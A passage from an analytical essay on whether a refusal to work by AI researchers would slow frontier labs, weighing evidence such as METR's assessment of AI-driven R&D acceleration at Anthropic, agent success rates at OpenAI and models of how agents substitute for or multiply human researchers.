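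However, the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave would have continued the same work at Microsoft, under the same boss and for similar pay. Stopping the work is a far bigger sacrifice, particularly for staff whose shares are worth millions. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa who resigns normally has only 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the United States.

Labs also have plenty of applicants, and the researchers who refuse to work on frontier AI would probably be those most worried about risk. Many of them may already work on safety, so their refusal could slow safety research more than model development. Their replacements would care less about the dangers, so labs might move just as fast but less cautiously.

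Earlier refusals by technology workers did more to change who did the work than to stop it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. The protest succeeded at Google, which let the contract lapse, but other contractors reportedly took over and the project continued. A strike at one AI lab would probably let the others overtake it, and researchers at Chinese labs would be unlikely to join an American walkout.

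A refusal to work by a few per cent of staff would barely change the pace of frontier AI, unless it changed company or government policy. A refusal by a third of the field would have a noticeable effect, but it would fade as replacements learned the work. How quickly it fades now depends partly on AI agents, which would remain available during a refusal.

### How much AI already speeds up the labs

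The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 key staff, and saw internal data on training, compute and models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to long extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that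 faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but called the figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

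Staff gave far higher numbers in informal Slack polls. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

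It isn't always clear what people mean by such numbers, either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. On one straightforward reading, the claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI. People who finish tasks in a quarter of the time haven't gained that much if most of those tasks are ones nobody would have bothered with before. For this reason, a METR (2026) survey of technical workers asked separately about gains in speed and value.

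Even if the twelvefold gain is real, it can be consistent with a doubling of the pace. Twelve times as much labour with the same compute gives 3.5 times the output if σ is 1, but only 1.8 times if it is 0.5. Taken at face value, the polls and METR's estimate fit the lower elasticity better. But a Slack poll is weak evidence for this, and progress in models also depends on training compute, so the gain in research may be larger than 1.7 times.

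Other measures show equally large gaps in the same direction. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher achieves, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Epoch AI had AI judges estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken without AI. The share of days with more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% to 8% in a year. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

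Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential material, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports complaints that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation and so can't act as a real check on the company. METR also noted that its index covers easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, Anthropic had little to gain from a finding that it was speeding up just as its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

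### Do agents replace researchers or multiply them?

The effect of losing researchers depends more on how AI agents contribute than on exactly how much they speed up research. If agents multiply what each person can do, a lab that loses half its researchers also loses half of what its agents achieve, but if they work as extra researchers, they carry on when people leave.

If σ is 1, the weights are equal and AI makes output 1.7 times as high, research labour must be about 2.8 times what people would supply alone. This could mean that each person does 2.8 times as much as before, or that AI agents add the equivalent of 1.8 human workforces to the existing one.

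| Output left after losing | Half the researchers | Nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Agents multiply each person's work | 71% | 32% |
| Agents work as extra researchers | 91% | 82% |

Today's labs look more like the upper row. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In McCandlish's summary, METR's view is that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

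According to OpenAI's figures, the estimated success rate of agents working alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code for serving models. A lab might therefore cope quite well without the people who watch its runs overnight, but it would struggle without its experts on serving models.

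Agents also need compute, which a lab could otherwise use for experiments. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. So a lab that replaces departed people with agents has less compute left for experiments, whereas the table assumes compute stays constant.

Cunningham and Shetty's apple trees show why agents might cushion a loss without making up for it. An agent is like a cheap robot that can reach only the lower branches. With λ as the share of apples within its reach, the share left on the tree is:

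λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds ideas. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the ideas and find them all, while the lab's people on their own would have found 39% of all the ideas in the same time. With no agents, losing half the people reduces the number of ideas found by 44%. With agents, it reduces the number by only 9%, from 76% of the total to 69%, though the number found among ideas that only people can reach still falls by 44%.

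Running more agents doesn't help once they have found the easier improvements. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty judged that agents could improve a well-optimised algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month, and that a second agent wouldn't add the same amount again. After that, progress depends on people until a stronger model arrives that can find harder improvements.

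Their evidence includes the speed contest in which Keller Jordan developed Muon, an optimizer that cut training time by 21%. Two improvements made with AI help saved about 1% each. METR later estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up, most of it on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder. Agents have improved greatly since then, and Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment suggests that the best of them now design small experiments better than experts do.

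For now, this probably makes the best people matter more. Researchers who find ideas that agents can't now account for more of what a lab would lose if people left, and each can direct more work than before. OpenAI reports that its heaviest users are pulling further ahead. From September to October, daily use rose 62% for the median researcher and 105% at the 90th percentile, though heavy use isn't the same as good research. Waiting for people also delays projects. METR (2026) had its staff simulate a working day with much more capable agents, and one participant imagined a six-week project with only about eight hours of agent work. The rest of the time went to running experiments and to humans deciding, reviewing and talking to each other. In a lab like that, losing one person with the authority to make decisions could delay the work of a thousand agents.

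This could change soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI that can fully automate AI research is more likely than not to arrive in 2027. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%. METR found no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data, and it isn't confident. If such AI does arrive soon, the lower row of the table will describe labs better than the upper one, and losing most of its researchers would slow a lab much less than it would today. Labs would also have less reason to listen to staff who threaten to leave.

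### Can less experienced people do frontier work with AI?

If AI lets a good engineer do what only an experienced researcher could do in 2024, the talent pool is larger than the earlier estimate of 7,000 to 44,000 people, and anyone who leaves is easier to replace. There is some evidence for this. *My picture of the present in AI* describes people at AI companies shifting towards work they lacked the skills or knowledge to do without AI.

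But agents do the tasks that newcomers used to learn on, and somebody still has to judge the results. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed automatic tests. A beginner who can't tell the good changes from the bad may produce a lot of work that an expert then has to check. Checking is most of the skill in a large training run, where a bad decision can waste weeks of compute.

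Labs don't seem to expect AI to turn beginners into frontier researchers quickly, since at least Anthropic has been hiring proportionally fewer junior technical staff. Learning on the job may be getting harder too. In a 2025 Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and scientists, staff said they now took questions to Claude first that they used to ask colleagues, which left fewer chances for mentoring. Some feared losing the deep skills they needed to check Claude's code.

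Nobody seems to have tested directly whether AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts at this kind of work. METR tried a suitable method in November 2026, when it randomly assigned people to one of two AI models and gave each person eight hours to speed up the same training script. Giving the same task to newcomers and to people from a frontier lab, with and without the newest model, would show how much of the experts' advantage remains when both groups use AI. If the advantage nearly disappeared, losing experienced staff would delay a lab by little more than the time it takes to hire replacements.
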